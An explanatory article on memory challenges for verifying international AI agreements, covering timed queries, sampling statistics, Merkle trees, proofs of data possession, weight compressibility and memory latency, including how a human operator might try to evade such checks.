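# Memory challenges for verifying AI compute: timed questions that test what a machine stores

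## What is a memory challenge, and why use one on AI hardware?

A memory challenge is a timed question that a computer has to answer about the data it stores. Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements have proposed it as a way for an outsider to check what the machines in an AI data centre store, even if the outsider trusts neither the owner nor the chips.

In a typical exchange, an inspector's device picks a random position, say number 7,340,112, and asks a server for the 32 bytes stored there. The device measures the time between sending the question and receiving the reply. The server fails if the bytes are wrong. It also fails if they are right but arrive after the deadline (the longest response time the inspector accepts), because it may have used the extra time to fetch the bytes from another machine or recompute them. A right answer within the deadline is a small piece of evidence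 that the server had those 32 bytes readily available, and the inspector gathers more evidence by asking about other positions.

The two sides are the prover and the verifier, terms that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, operates the hardware and makes claims about it. The verifier, which may be a government body or a third party, checks those claims. The verifier does not trust the prover's hardware or software, so it must use its own clock. Otherwise, the prover could make its server report any time it chose.

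### Memory, hashes and seeds

An AI server has several kinds of memory, and a hidden file could be in more than one of them. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey about experiments at the company Amodo Design, counts anything that stores information as memory. Registers and caches are small stores on the processor chip that hold what the chip is working on. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the same package as the AI chip and holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while the chip runs it. DRAM is the server's ordinary working memory. HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, and both lose their contents when the power goes off. Solid-state drives (SSDs) keep their contents without power, but they take microseconds to return data, while DRAM takes about a tenth of a microsecond.

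On a modern computer, as samdorey explains, a program sees only virtual addresses, which the operating system and part of the processor translate into physical locations. When DRAM fills up, the operating system can move data to disk and bring it back when the program next asks for it. So a server can return the right bytes for an address even if they weren't in DRAM when the question arrived. Only the response time gives any information about where the data was, because a correct reply shows just that the server could retrieve it.

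Memory challenges also use a few ideas from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and with a good hash function nobody can predict the string without doing the calculation, or find a second input that gives the same one. This lets a prover commit to data without revealing it. The prover hands over the hash now, and if the verifier inspects the data later, it can hash the data again to see whether anything has changed.

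Such a commitment matters because an AI company will not let a rival's inspector read its model weights out of memory 32 bytes at a time. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which only hashes leave the prover's facility. When the verifier selects some hashes to check, the underlying data goes into an isolated auditing environment inside the prover's building, which outputs little more than a verdict.

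A seed is a short random number that a program can expand into a much longer stream of data, which is identical every time. If the verifier wants a server to hold many terabytes of known data, it can send a seed and have the server generate the data, instead of sending all of it.

The last idea is incompressible data, meaning data with no description shorter than itself. A prover could replace a memory full of zeros with a one-line instruction to write zeros, and use the freed space for something else, but random numbers can't be shortened this way. Data generated from a seed looks random, but the seed is itself a very short description of it, so a verifier who sends a seed needs the data to be slow to regenerate. The design that samdorey tested makes each block depend on the hashes of earlier blocks, so a prover who threw a block away would have to redo a long run of hashing to get it back.

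### Showing that data is present, and that no room is left

Cankaya wrote the *System Overview* in 2026 as a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper is openly a draft, written to invite corrections. Memory challenges are an optional part of the system it describes, and it gives two uses for them.

One use of a memory challenge is to show that a machine stores particular information. Suppose a prover declares that a certain server is running an approved model. The verifier can request pieces of that model's data at unpredictable positions and check whether correct answers come back promptly. If they do, the declaration has some support, because a server loaded with a different model would have to fetch the approved model's data from somewhere else in time to answer.

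The other use is to show that no free memory or storage remains. A verifier cannot ask for a file whose existence it only suspects, and a dishonest prover will say that there is no such file. The verifier therefore has the prover fill all of the machine's memory and storage with incompressible noise, leaving no room for a hidden file, and then asks about random positions in the noise. If a server has 1,000 gigabytes of memory in all and the prover keeps back 50 gigabytes for a hidden model, at most 950 gigabytes of noise will fit, and the server will not hold the answers to about one question in twenty.

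Cankaya treats this as a case of the first use because the verifier tests only for the presence of the noise, with the same timed questions. If the verifier knows how much the machine can hold, and the noise takes up all of it, the verifier can infer that the machine stores nothing else.

Any trick that defeats a test for presence therefore also defeats a test for absence. If a server can get answers from its neighbour without missing the deadline, it may pass as full while half empty. The subtraction also adds a weakness, because questions cannot reveal a machine's total capacity. The verifier has to learn that from inspection or from the manufacturer, and an unlisted memory module, or spare flash inside a drive that the owner's software cannot normally reach, would leave room for uncounted data. Cankaya lists such spare flash among the open questions.

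The idea of filling a device's memory to prove it clean predates its use on AI hardware. Security researchers devised software protocols in which a verifier instructs a cheap internet-connected device to erase its memory and send back proof. The aim was to remove malware without special hardware or physical access to the device. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) present their *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* as the first empirical analysis of such protocols, many of which nobody had tried on real devices. Their work deals with malicious code on a small device, whereas the opponent in an AI data centre is the operator, who may have help from a state's engineers. What samdorey calls a memory wipe is meant to stop undeclared data from surviving on a cluster from one period to the next.

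### Who distrusts whom

Most of this research assumes an agreement between rivals, usually states, to limit some kinds of AI work. Baker and colleagues give the standard reason such an agreement needs checking: a state that holds back while its rival carries on puts itself at a disadvantage, so each may refuse to hold back unless it can tell what the other is doing. They cite arms control as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, draw on the same history, noting that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War widened the range of treaties that were politically possible. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort.

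Cankaya's examples of possible rules include a duty to report every AI system during and after training, with a cryptographic commitment to each checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training). Another rule would allow developers to deploy only models on an agreed list. Under rules like these, a verifier wants to confirm that the prover's declared servers do not also hold an undeclared model, checkpoint or dataset.

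It would be much easier to have the chips report what they are running, and some AI chips already have security features that can sign a statement about their software. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip, and rivals have reason to doubt each other's chips. Baker and colleagues note that this on-chip approach offers the most transparency of any but faces severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. In Cankaya's threat model (the list of what an opponent can do), any processor that a party did not make domestically stays untrusted, even after that party has inspected it. He cites a demonstration in which researchers planted a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical doping of its silicon. Because this added no circuitry and did not change the layout, the function was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

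The main attraction of a memory challenge is that the verifier doesn't have to trust a signature. The test relies on limits to how much a device can hold and how fast data can travel or a processor can compute, and these limits apply even to a compromised chip. Some trust is still needed, because the verifier must have its own timing device in or near the prover's building and must know that nobody has changed the wiring there. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the people who enter the data centre, the cabling of the verifier's instruments, the outer perimeter, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers.

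The prover in this threat model is about as strong as possible: a government working with all its domestic companies, with some of the best cyber-attackers in the world. The verifier isn't trusted either, since it may be a similar alliance hoping to use the inspection to steal weights, code or training data. The hashes and the auditing environment are there to guard against this.

Against opponents like that, a demand for perfect security would sink any scheme. Cankaya makes the problem easier by assuming a covert adversary, a notion he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat, but only if it expects to get away with it. In Cankaya's summary, the verifier deters cheating when

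p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C is what getting caught would cost the cheater, and G is what the cheater expects to gain. If exposure would cost a state a hundred times what it stood to gain, any detection chance above 1% would make cheating a bad bet. The cheater also has to stay hidden every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. That suits a method built on random questions, which will miss some cheating on any given day.

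The assumption is reasonable for a party that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while breaking it, but not for one that is ready to leave. The inequality is also harder to apply in practice than it looks, because the verifier can't tell from an anomaly alone what caused it. A wrong answer might come from a hidden model or from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A late answer might come from a detour to another machine or from jitter, the random variation in how long a link or device takes to respond. Cankaya concedes that a cheater who can pass off failures as malfunctions has less to fear, and that a verifier who treats every malfunction as a violation will soon wreck the agreement. He also notes that a state can practise its attack in secret on a replica of the equipment and use it only once it works reliably, which lowers p, perhaps without the verifier ever knowing.

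### How a prover might cheat

Cankaya lists four ways a prover could try to pass a memory challenge without holding the data, or while holding it somewhere other than where it claims to. To work, a memory challenge must address each of them.

- Outsource storage: can the prover keep the data on another machine and fetch the right piece before the deadline?
- Recompute on demand: can the prover throw the data away and rebuild the right piece in time?
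- Outsource computation: can a faster machine elsewhere do the rebuilding and send back the result?
- Disable the checker: can the prover switch off, deceive or take over the device that asks the questions and times the replies?

The first three depend on timing, and measurement can settle them for a given set of machines. The fourth depends on physical security and on how simple the verifier can make its device, so a tighter deadline does not help with it.

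### What lies outside its reach

A memory challenge can only test a machine that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues distinguish between finding undeclared uses of declared computing clusters and finding undeclared clusters, and treat both as necessary. Memory challenges can help with the first. To find undeclared clusters, a verifier has to rely on other methods, such as chip tracking, intelligence work and whistleblowers among the people who build and supply data centres.

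Even at a declared site, a prover could evade a memory challenge by moving data out of the building. It could move a forbidden model onto a few drives, carry them out, pass the check and carry them back in. Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips rather than datasets or algorithms partly because stored information takes up so little physical space. Timed questions can't prevent this kind of evasion, so the verifier depends on whoever monitors what enters and leaves the building.

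A memory challenge also doesn't show what computation the prover does with the data it holds. Cankaya considers covert use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a disinformation campaign, the hardest violation to catch. The prover would hold exactly the weights it declared and answer every challenge correctly and on time. To catch this, a verifier needs evidence about what goes in and out of the machines. Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, can provide it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that a verifier can later require the prover to show that its declared workloads account for that traffic.

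## How can a few random questions show that a large amount of data is held?

A server that has thrown away a twentieth of its data can still answer nineteen questions out of twenty, so one correct reply tells the verifier very little. A hundred correct replies tell it much more. If the server is missing a fraction f of its blocks and the verifier picks a position at random, the question misses the gap with probability 1 − f. If the verifier picks k positions independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching the server at least once is therefore

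P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

This takes for granted that a server without a block can't produce it in time, which is what the deadline is for.

If a fraction f of the data is missing, the chance that k random questions all miss the gap is (1 − f)^k. To be 99% sure of catching the gap, the verifier must bring that chance down to 0.01, which takes about 4.6/f questions when the gap is small. On a server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory, 459 questions are enough if 1% of the data (10 gigabytes) is missing. If only 0.005% (50 megabytes) is missing, the verifier needs about 92,100.

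| Share missing | Amount missing | Questions for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 GB | 90 |
| 1% | 10 GB | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1 GB | 4,603 |
| 0.005% | 50 MB | about 92,100 |

The formula doesn't include the total size of the memory, so a verifier looking for a 1% gap asks 459 questions whether the server holds a gigabyte or a petabyte. Similarly, a pollster needs no larger sample for a large country than for a small one. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives nearly the same figure for a file of 10,000 blocks, where checking 460 randomly chosen blocks exposes a 1% loss with a probability above 99%.

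Small gaps are hard to detect. If just one of those 10,000 blocks is missing, the verifier has to ask for 9,900 different blocks, almost the whole file, to have a 99% chance of noticing. How much this matters depends on what the prover might want to hide. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, or 1.6% of the server in the table, and the verifier would probably detect a gap that size with 286 questions. An encryption key needs a gap so small that the verifier couldn't detect it with any practical number of questions. So the verifier has to decide the smallest thing worth finding before choosing how many questions to ask.

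The formula also counts a single wrong answer as a detection. Real memory sometimes makes errors, so a verifier may want to allow one wrong answer. It would then need about 660 questions instead of 459 to detect 1% missing data with the same confidence.

The test works only if the prover can't predict the positions. If it knew which 459 blocks the verifier would ask for, it could keep those blocks, about 15 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, and delete everything else. The test still works if the prover knows how the verifier chooses positions and how many questions to expect. In the scheme by Ateniese and colleagues, the client draws a fresh random key for every challenge and derives the positions from it. In an AI data centre, the random numbers would have to come from the verifier's own device, for the same reason that the clock does.

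### How the verifier knows the right answer

The simplest way to check an answer is to compare it with a copy of the data. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, point out that a customer who kept a copy of a file can compare randomly chosen blocks with that copy. That would work for public data, but the owner of a secret model won't hand over a copy.

A verifier who has the data only temporarily can prepare answers in advance. In the basic version that Juels and Kaliski describe, the verifier picks a secret key, hashes it together with the whole file, and keeps only the key and the hash. Later it reveals the key and asks the prover for the hash. Each prepared answer works only once, because the prover then knows the key, and the prover has to read the entire file every time. A variant that takes less work prepares each answer from a few hundred random blocks, but the verifier still eventually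 runs out of prepared answers.

If the purpose is only to fill the memory, the verifier can invent the data. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes two protocols. In the first, the verifier sends as much random data as the memory can hold, and in the second, it sends a short seed from which the device computes the data. The verifier can also work out the right answers from the seed, but the data must be slow to recompute.

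The remaining method, a Merkle tree, works for data that the verifier has never seen. Suppose the prover has four blocks, A, B, C and D, and both sides use a hash function H. The prover first hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

- hA = H(A), hB = H(B), hC = H(C), hD = H(D)
- hAB = H(hA, hB) and hCD = H(hC, hD)
- root = H(hAB, hCD)

The prover gives the verifier the root before the questions begin. When the verifier asks for block C, the prover returns C with hD and hAB. The verifier hashes C, combines the result with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and checks that the result matches the root. To pass off a false block as C, the prover would have to find a second input with the same hash somewhere along this path, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

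The proof stays short because doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to it. A thousand gigabytes cut into 4-kilobyte blocks gives about 244 million blocks, and the proof for any one of them contains 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

However, a matching root shows only that the block is the one the prover committed to. A prover could build a valid tree over a trillion zeros and store almost nothing. The root is useful evidence about a model only if something else links it to that model. In Cankaya's system, the auditing environment could establish that link by loading the committed data and checking that it reproduces an output the prover has already logged.

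### Stopping the prover from storing answers

Replying with a block's hash instead of the block itself would keep the reply short and the data private, but it would also let the prover pass without storing the data. The prover could hash every 4-kilobyte block once, keep the 32-byte hashes and delete the blocks. It would then pass every test using 1/128 of the storage.

To stop the prover from computing answers in advance, the verifier usually sends a fresh random number, or nonce, with each question and asks for the hash of the nonce followed by the block. The prover then needs the block to answer. The nonce must come first with widely used hash functions such as SHA-256, which process their input from front to back and carry forward only a small internal state. If the nonce came last, the prover could save the state reached at the end of each block, delete the block, and finish the calculation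 when the nonce arrived.

With this defence, the verifier can't check an answer without the block, so it needs its own copy, a seed to regenerate it, or someone it trusts to do the check. For confidential data, Cankaya would treat the answers like any other committed hashes and later open a sample of them in the auditing environment. The prover therefore has to answer before it knows which answers will be inspected. In the formula, k is then the number of answers opened, so a verifier that asks 10,000 questions and opens 459 of the answers has the same detection power as if it had asked only 459.

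### Provable data possession

Cryptographers worked on a similar problem for cloud storage. A customer uploads a file, deletes the original, and wants to know whether the company still has it. The company might hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation, or delete files that nobody reads and sell the space again.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, let the customer check this without downloading the file and with only a small, fixed amount of information of its own. Before uploading, the customer computes a tag for each block, treating the block as a large number b. The tag for block number i is

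T_i = (h(W_i) · g^b)^d mod N,

where N and g are public numbers, d is a secret exponent, h is a hash function, and W_i combines a secret value with the block's number, so that a tag for one block can't vouch for another. The server stores the tags along with the file.

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the server can merge the tags of hundreds of blocks into a single number that the customer can use to check the sum of those blocks. In each challenge, the customer sends a key that selects the blocks, a second key that gives each selected block a random multiplier, and a new number g^s, keeping the exponent s secret. The server returns the merged tag and a hash of g^s raised to the weighted sum of the blocks. The customer uses its secrets to remove the h(W_i) parts from the merged tag, which leaves g raised to the same weighted sum. It then raises this to the power s, hashes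 the result and checks that it matches the server's hash.

The random multipliers stop the server from storing sums of blocks instead of the blocks themselves, and the fresh g^s stops it from reusing an old reply. For a 4-gigabyte file split into a million blocks, Ateniese and colleagues calculate that the server stores an extra 128 megabytes of tags. The customer keeps about 3 kilobytes, sends 168 bytes per challenge and receives 148 bytes back.

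This would be awkward to use as a memory challenge. Whoever makes the tags has to see the data, so if the weights are secret, the auditing environment would probably have to make them. The arithmetic is also slow. Even a faster version, which leaves out the multipliers and so proves only that the server has the sum of the requested blocks, took about 0.4 seconds to check a 64-megabyte file. That is far too long for the response time to show whether the data was in DRAM or on a disk.

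### Proofs of retrievability

A customer may care about losses much smaller than 1%, since one wrong bit can ruin an encrypted file. Juels and Kaliski therefore use an error-correcting code, which adds extra blocks that the customer can use to rebuild damaged ones. In their example, the customer divides the file into groups of 223 blocks and expands each group to 255. The customer can recover a group if at most 16 of its 255 blocks are corrupted.

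If a server could identify which blocks belonged to the same group, it could destroy data by corrupting 17 of them, and random questions would be very unlikely to find the damage. So the customer encrypts the blocks and shuffles them into a secret order. To ruin a group, the server must now damage blocks blindly across the file until some group happens to lose 17, and by then the damage is widespread enough for random sampling to detect. The code makes the loss of a single block harmless, though no easier to find.

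The customer also mixes in random check blocks, called sentinels, which the server can't tell apart from the encrypted data. In each challenge, the customer asks for the values of some sentinels. For a 2-gigabyte file with a million sentinels, the stored file grows by about 15%, and the customer can check 1,000 sentinels a day for nearly three years before using them all. If the server corrupts 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the file becomes unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000. Each challenge has at least a 71.3% chance of exposing the damage, so the chance that it goes undetected through 12 challenges is less than one in a million. The sampling formula would give 99.3% for a single challenge, but Juels and Kaliski get a lower figure because their proof also covers a server that returns a damaged block correctly up to three-quarters of the time.

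Error correction helps much less when a verifier is looking for hidden space. If a server leaves out 50 megabytes of a fill, it has 50 megabytes free, even if the missing part can be rebuilt. The verifier therefore still has to ask the 92,100 questions.

### Having the data and having it here

Both schemes prove that the prover can obtain the data. Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, state the security goal in terms of extraction: it should be possible to recover the customer's data from any prover that passes the check. In the formal definition that Juels and Kaliski use, an extraction program puts question after question to a frozen snapshot of the server and reassembles the file from the replies. If the server passes the ordinary challenges often enough, this program must succeed except with a very small probability. (A live server could still pass the challenges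 and then refuse to hand over the file.)

The definition does not specify where the data is kept. The server could keep it on a tape, split it among several companies or fetch it from another country, and the proof would still be valid. Ateniese and colleagues allow the server to store the file however it likes, including in compressed form. This is fine for a storage customer, who only wants the file back. A verifier that wants to know what is in a particular server's memory also needs a time limit on responses. Juels and Kaliski hint at this when they suggest treating any block that arrives after an agreed response time as missing.

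The scheme also assumes that the file never changes. A working AI server constantly rewrites parts of its memory, but its weights stay fixed while it answers users' requests, so they are a better target for these methods than the rest of its memory.

### Model weights as the claimed data

Even so, correct answers about model weights are weaker evidence of occupied memory than correct answers about random numbers.

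Weights are confidential, so the verifier normally has only a root that the prover supplied. A prover could generate noise from a seed, call it a model and commit to it. If it could regenerate blocks quickly enough, it would answer every question correctly while storing little more than the seed. Running the committed model in the auditing environment would expose this particular trick, because a model with random weights doesn't produce sensible output.

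A subtler problem is that real weights are partly compressible. Developers often store them in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the number's rough size) and seven for its digits. Most weights are close to zero and of similar size, so the same few exponents keep recurring. *ZipServ* (2026) measured the weights of several leading open models and found that the 8-bit exponent carried only 2.57 to 2.74 bits of information. A weight therefore needs about 10.6 bits instead of 16, and the file can shrink by a factor of about 1.51 without losing any information. *LCT* (2026) calculates almost the same figure, 10.464 bits, for numbers drawn from a standard bell curve.

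A prover can use this saving while the model is running. With the method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), a GPU keeps the weights at about 70% of their original size and decompresses them as needed. A declared model with 70 billion parameters then takes up about 98 gigabytes instead of the 140 it needs in BF16, which frees 42 gigabytes, more than enough for an undeclared model with 8 billion parameters. The prover can still reproduce every block of the declared file exactly, so f is zero and the sampling formula gives a detection probability of zero, however many questions the verifier asks.

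The verifier could allow for compression by counting correct answers about 140 gigabytes of weights as evidence of only 93 gigabytes of occupied memory. The prover may need even less memory than that, because the 1.51 compression ratio comes from looking at weights one at a time. A prover might find patterns across many weights, or store two similar checkpoints as one model plus a list of differences. Nobody can show in general that a file has no shorter description, and the prover knows far more than the verifier about how the weights were produced.

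A model may also exist in several numerical formats. A prover with 16-bit weights can round any of them to 8 bits on request, so correct answers about the 8-bit version don't show that the prover stores it. A prover with only the 8-bit weights can't recover the 16-bit originals, because rounding destroys digits. But if someone made the 16-bit file by converting 8-bit weights, the extra bits contain no new information, and the prover can answer questions about the 16-bit file while storing half as much data.

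Cloud customers have met this problem with encryption. A patent document, *Remote verification of file protections for cloud data storage*, describes a provider that claims to store a file encrypted but keeps it unencrypted and computes the encrypted version only when the customer asks. *Hourglass schemes* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) imposes a resource requirement so that producing the claimed format on demand takes substantial resources. As van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge, this can't guarantee that the provider stores only the encrypted version, but it gives a provider that wants to save money a strong reason not to keep an extra copy. A government hiding a model would care much less about the price of storage, so a verifier that needs to know how much memory is occupied does better to fill that memory with random data it chooses.

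## What does the response time reveal about where data is?

A machine reads nearby memory faster than distant memory, so the response time is evidence of where the data was. This evidence is stronger when the difference in speed is larger and the verifier can measure it more accurately.

### How long each kind of memory takes

Engineers usually measure the delay of a memory with a pointer chase. They fill a region of memory with addresses, each giving the location of the next, and have the processor read them in that order. The processor can't start a read until it has the result of the one before, so the total time divided by the number of reads gives the delay of a single read. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) applies the method to two generations of Nvidia GPU, Hopper and the later Blackwell. The delay jumps each time the region outgrows one of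 the chip's caches.

The GPU figures in the table below come from *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (Manjunath and Ramachandra, 2026), which reports a pointer chase on a Hopper GPU. In *Every μs Matters* (2026), Shen, Korzh and colleagues bounced a single value between two Blackwell GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. They calculated that a write takes 0.792 microseconds (µs) to reach the other GPU. A read has to go there and back, so it should take about 1.6 µs.

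The figures for DRAM, another server's memory and the fastest SSDs come from Cankaya, who collected them from manufacturers and earlier studies. The figure for another server's memory assumes remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads the other machine's memory with little help from that machine's processor. The rows marked "typical" are rough values for common equipment, not results from these studies. One of these rows is for CXL, a standard for adding memory to a server over the same wiring as its expansion cards.

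| Where the data is | Time for one small read | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's L1 cache | 17 ns | Manjunath and Ramachandra |
| GPU's L2 cache | 145 ns | Manjunath and Ramachandra |
| GPU's own HBM | 353 ns | Manjunath and Ramachandra |
| Server's DRAM, read by its main processor | about 100 ns | Cankaya |
| CXL memory | 200–400 ns | typical |
| Another GPU's memory, over NVLink | about 1.6 µs | estimate from Shen and colleagues |
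| Another server's DRAM, over RDMA | 1–2 µs | Cankaya |
| Fastest SSDs | 3–6 µs | Cankaya |
| Ordinary flash SSD | 50–100 µs | typical |
| Hard disk | 5–10 ms | typical |

Caches are fast because they are small and sit on the processor chip. The L1 cache is next to the cores that use it, while the L2 cache serves the whole chip, so a request to L2 travels further. DRAM and HBM are slower because a request has to leave the processor chip, and because they store each bit as a tiny electric charge. To read one bit, the memory has to open a whole row of bits and amplify their charges.

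HBM looks slower than DRAM in the table mainly because a GPU did the reading. GPUs handle many requests at once, but each one takes longer. *Exploring the Performance Benefit of Hybrid Memory System on HPC Environments* (2017) compared the two on the same machine and found latencies of 154.0 ns for HBM and 130.4 ns for DRAM. HBM's advantage is that it moves more data per second.

Each step further down the table adds equipment. A request to CXL memory travels as packets over a serial link and through a controller. An NVLink read crosses to another GPU, often through a switch, and RDMA adds two network cards and a cable. A flash drive has to compare the charge in its cells with several voltage levels and correct any errors. The 3–6 µs figure is for Intel's P5800X, which uses a faster material than flash. In a hard disk, an arm moves to the right track, and then the disk turns until the data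 reaches the arm. Half a turn takes 4.2 milliseconds at 7,200 revolutions a minute.

Even the memory of a single GPU has more than one response time. In *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read about 100,000 random addresses from one core and found two groups of response times. The reads took about 490 or 655 clock cycles on an H200, a Hopper GPU, and about 552 or 920 on a Blackwell B200. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon, and a core waits longer for memory on the far side. The B200's difference of 368 cycles is about 0.2 µs at a clock rate just under 2 GHz, and a verifier has to accept the slower reads as honest.

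The response time also depends on where the nearest copy of the data is, which may not be where the data is supposed to be. On Nvidia's Grace Hopper, which combines a CPU and a GPU, *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) found that data from another GPU's HBM arrived faster than data from local DRAM if the HBM data was already in the L2 cache. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) notes that a pointer chase over a region much smaller than half the L2 cache doesn't measure the main memory. The verifier's questions have to range over all the claimed data, because a second question about the same block may only test the cache.

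### From the question to the reply

The memory read is only a small part of what the verifier's clock measures. The whole response time is

T = travel to the server + network card + software + lookup + return.

Signals in a fibre cover a metre in about 5 ns, so 10 metres of cable add 0.1 µs to the round trip. At each end, a network card converts between signals and data and passes the data over PCIe, the wiring that connects cards to the processor. Cankaya cites a delay of less than 0.8 µs for one Nvidia network card.

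Software can take much longer than all of this. A program that constantly checks for new questions notices them almost immediately, while one that waits for the operating system to wake it loses several microseconds. If the data is in a GPU and the server starts a new GPU program for each question, that step alone takes about 10 µs, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), so a 0.35 µs read from HBM would barely change the total.

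Measurements of one common software library give an idea of the overhead. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) timed Blackwell GPUs reading 512 bytes from each other's memory. Reads within a server, over NVLink, took 2.0 to 4.2 µs. Reads between servers, over a fast network called InfiniBand, took 16 to 18 µs, about ten times the round trip that Cankaya gives for RDMA. But a cheating prover could write leaner software, so a verifier shouldn't assume the prover's reads would be that slow.

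### Where to put the deadline

A deadline works only if it is later than the slowest honest reply and earlier than the fastest dishonest one. Suppose honest replies take 2 µs, give or take 0.1 µs, and fetching the data from another server adds at least 1 µs. A deadline of 2.5 µs then separates honest replies from dishonest ones. If honest replies sometimes take 4 µs, any deadline will reject some honest replies or accept some dishonest ones.

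Honest replies are sometimes much slower than usual. When Manjunath and Ramachandra repeated a bandwidth test ten times on one GPU, eight runs agreed to within 0.6%, one was up to 8% slower, and one ran at about half speed. The clock rate hadn't changed, and they couldn't explain either slow run. In a separate test, running other work on the same group of cores didn't change the typical delay of a read but made the slowest 1% of reads slower. A verifier who bases the deadline on the typical reply will therefore raise false alarms on a busy machine.

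Rare delays matter because the verifier asks so many questions. If it allows no late replies, 459 questions give it a 99% chance of catching a server that keeps 1% of its data elsewhere. But if one honest reply in 1,000 is late, an honest server has a 37% chance of at least one late reply over those 459 questions. Allowing up to three late replies cuts the risk of a false alarm to about 0.1%, but it also cuts the chance of detection to about 74%. Asking 915 questions with the same allowance raises the chance of detection back to 99%, with a false-alarm risk of about 1.4%.

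### Response-time domains

Cankaya suggests dividing memory into response-time domains, which are sets of storage locations whose response times the verifier's instrument can't tell apart. The boundaries depend on the instrument and its location, so two memories can be in different domains for one instrument and in the same domain for another.

A block could be in a server's own DRAM or in the DRAM of the server next to it, which takes 1.5 µs longer to reach. If the verifier's device sits in a PCIe slot or right at the server's network port, and the software is well tuned, jitter is tens to a few hundred nanoseconds. Cankaya estimates that the extra delay would be about ten times larger than this jitter, which would put the two memories in separate domains. If the device is instead several busy switches away, messages wait behind other traffic for tens of microseconds. A single reply could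 then have come from either server, so the two memories are in the same domain. A hard disk would still be in its own domain because it is thousands of microseconds slower.

This example is based on the known delays of the parts, not on a test of the whole arrangement. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used a probe on the network to tell one server's DRAM from another's. He lists measurements from a PCIe slot, from the network port and from behind switches as remaining work.

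Links between GPUs provide clear examples of domains. In Nvidia's DGX-2, a server whose GPUs all connect through a set of switches, *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (2019) found the same delay between every pair of GPUs. Timing there could distinguish a GPU's own memory from a neighbour's, but not one neighbour's memory from another's. On a machine with two GPUs, access took about 5 µs locally, 8 µs over a direct link and 13 µs over PCIe. Newer systems have larger shared domains. *Harvest* (2026) describes racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs.

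### Averaging out the jitter

A verifier whose device is too far away for a single reply to settle the matter can average many. If the jitter has a standard deviation σ and the rounds are independent, the mean of n rounds has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With jitter of 50 µs and a gap of 1.5 µs, the verifier might want the noise of the mean down to a fifth of the gap, or 0.3 µs. That takes

n = (50 / 0.3)² ≈ 28,000 rounds.

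If the verifier sets the threshold halfway between the honest and dishonest mean response times, it makes the wrong decision about 0.6% of the time. At one question per millisecond, the test takes 28 seconds.

The rounds have to be independent, but network traffic comes in bursts. If a burst delays 100 rounds in a row by similar amounts, 28,000 rounds carry about as much information as 280 independent ones. The noise in the mean is then 3 µs, twice the gap.

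Averaging also works poorly when most of the data is where it should be. If only 1% of the blocks are on another server, only 1% of the replies are late, and the mean shifts by 0.015 µs instead of 1.5 µs. The number of rounds grows with the square of the precision, so the verifier would need 10,000 times as many, or about 278 million, which takes more than three days at one per millisecond. Looking at the fastest replies instead of the mean doesn't help, because the 99% of blocks that are still local supply plenty of them.

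Making the gap larger works better. The verifier can turn its question into a pointer chase, in which the machine calculates each position from the block it has just read and replies only at the end. A chain of 100,000 reads from local DRAM takes about 10 milliseconds. If 1% of the blocks are on another server, 1,000 of the reads each take 1.5 µs longer, which adds 1.5 milliseconds. The network's jitter enters only once, and at 50 µs it is a thirtieth of that difference. (If the other server holds all the data, the prover can forward the whole question there, and the extra delay shrinks back to one round trip.)

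### When the prover controls the error

Jitter averages out over many rounds, but a prover can also make every reply faster. Suppose the declared equipment answers in 6.0 µs on average and fetching the data from another server would take 7.5 µs, so the verifier accepts any mean below 6.75 µs. The prover secretly installs a better network card and faster software, which together save 2 µs per reply. It can now fetch every block from the other server and still average 5.5 µs, and running more rounds would only measure that average more precisely.

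*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure where such an error could occur. The verifier subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each round's response time, averages the results and compares the average with a threshold. If the real delay is 1 µs shorter than the allowance, the prover gains 1 µs in every round. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of use and do not claim they would withstand a determined opponent.

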